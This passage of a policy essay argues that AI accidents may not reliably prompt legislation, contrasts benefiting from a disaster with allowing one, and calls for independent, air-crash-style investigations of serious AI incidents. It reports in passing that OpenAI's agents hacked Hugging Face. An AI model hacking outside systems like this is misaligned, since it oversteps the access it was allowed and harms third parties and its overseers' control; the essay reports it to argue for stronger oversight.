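But legislators can just as easily lose interest. Congress didn't pass the PATCH Act after WannaCry, and the Hugging Face attack did much less visible harm. A company that repairs its systems and resumes work within weeks may convince people that it has the problem under control. Governments may also take more control of dangerous AI for themselves without reducing the danger to everyone else.

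The next disaster may be large. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot" and says it may be the last one. If each serious accident had a one-in-five chance of being too large to recover from, and governments needed three accidents before they acted, the chance of surviving all three would be about 51%.

Expecting a disaster to help one's cause is different from being willing to let one happen. An advocate whose proposals become popular after an attack benefits from it, as a security firm does. An advocate who found a dangerous flaw and kept quiet so that an accident would frighten Congress would be deliberately leaving the threat in place, and would deserve the same criticism as an agency that hoards flaws. There is no sign that safety advocates have done this, and METR responded to the attack by asking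 for better investigations.

Advocates can prepare for the next accident without hoping for it. The drug bill was ready when thalidomide made it popular. A detailed bill based on Amodei's proposals would give legislators a better option than a hurried response to an accident, and it could also pass without one.

They would also need to know why the accident happened. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7–13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), although it had missed warning signs before then. A commenter on the report's forum version called OpenAI's conditions for access extremely restrictive. The commenter wants outsiders to have the kind of access and independence that American air-crash investigators have, and wants the law to require this if companies don't volunteer it. METR wants independent experts to be able to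 run the models involved and analyse their training data.

Congress could require this for every serious incident. Companies would worry about trade secrets, but investigators could keep those confidential and still publish the causes. The law would cost developers far less than a pause, so a company that opposed it would have trouble convincing anyone that it wanted stricter limits.
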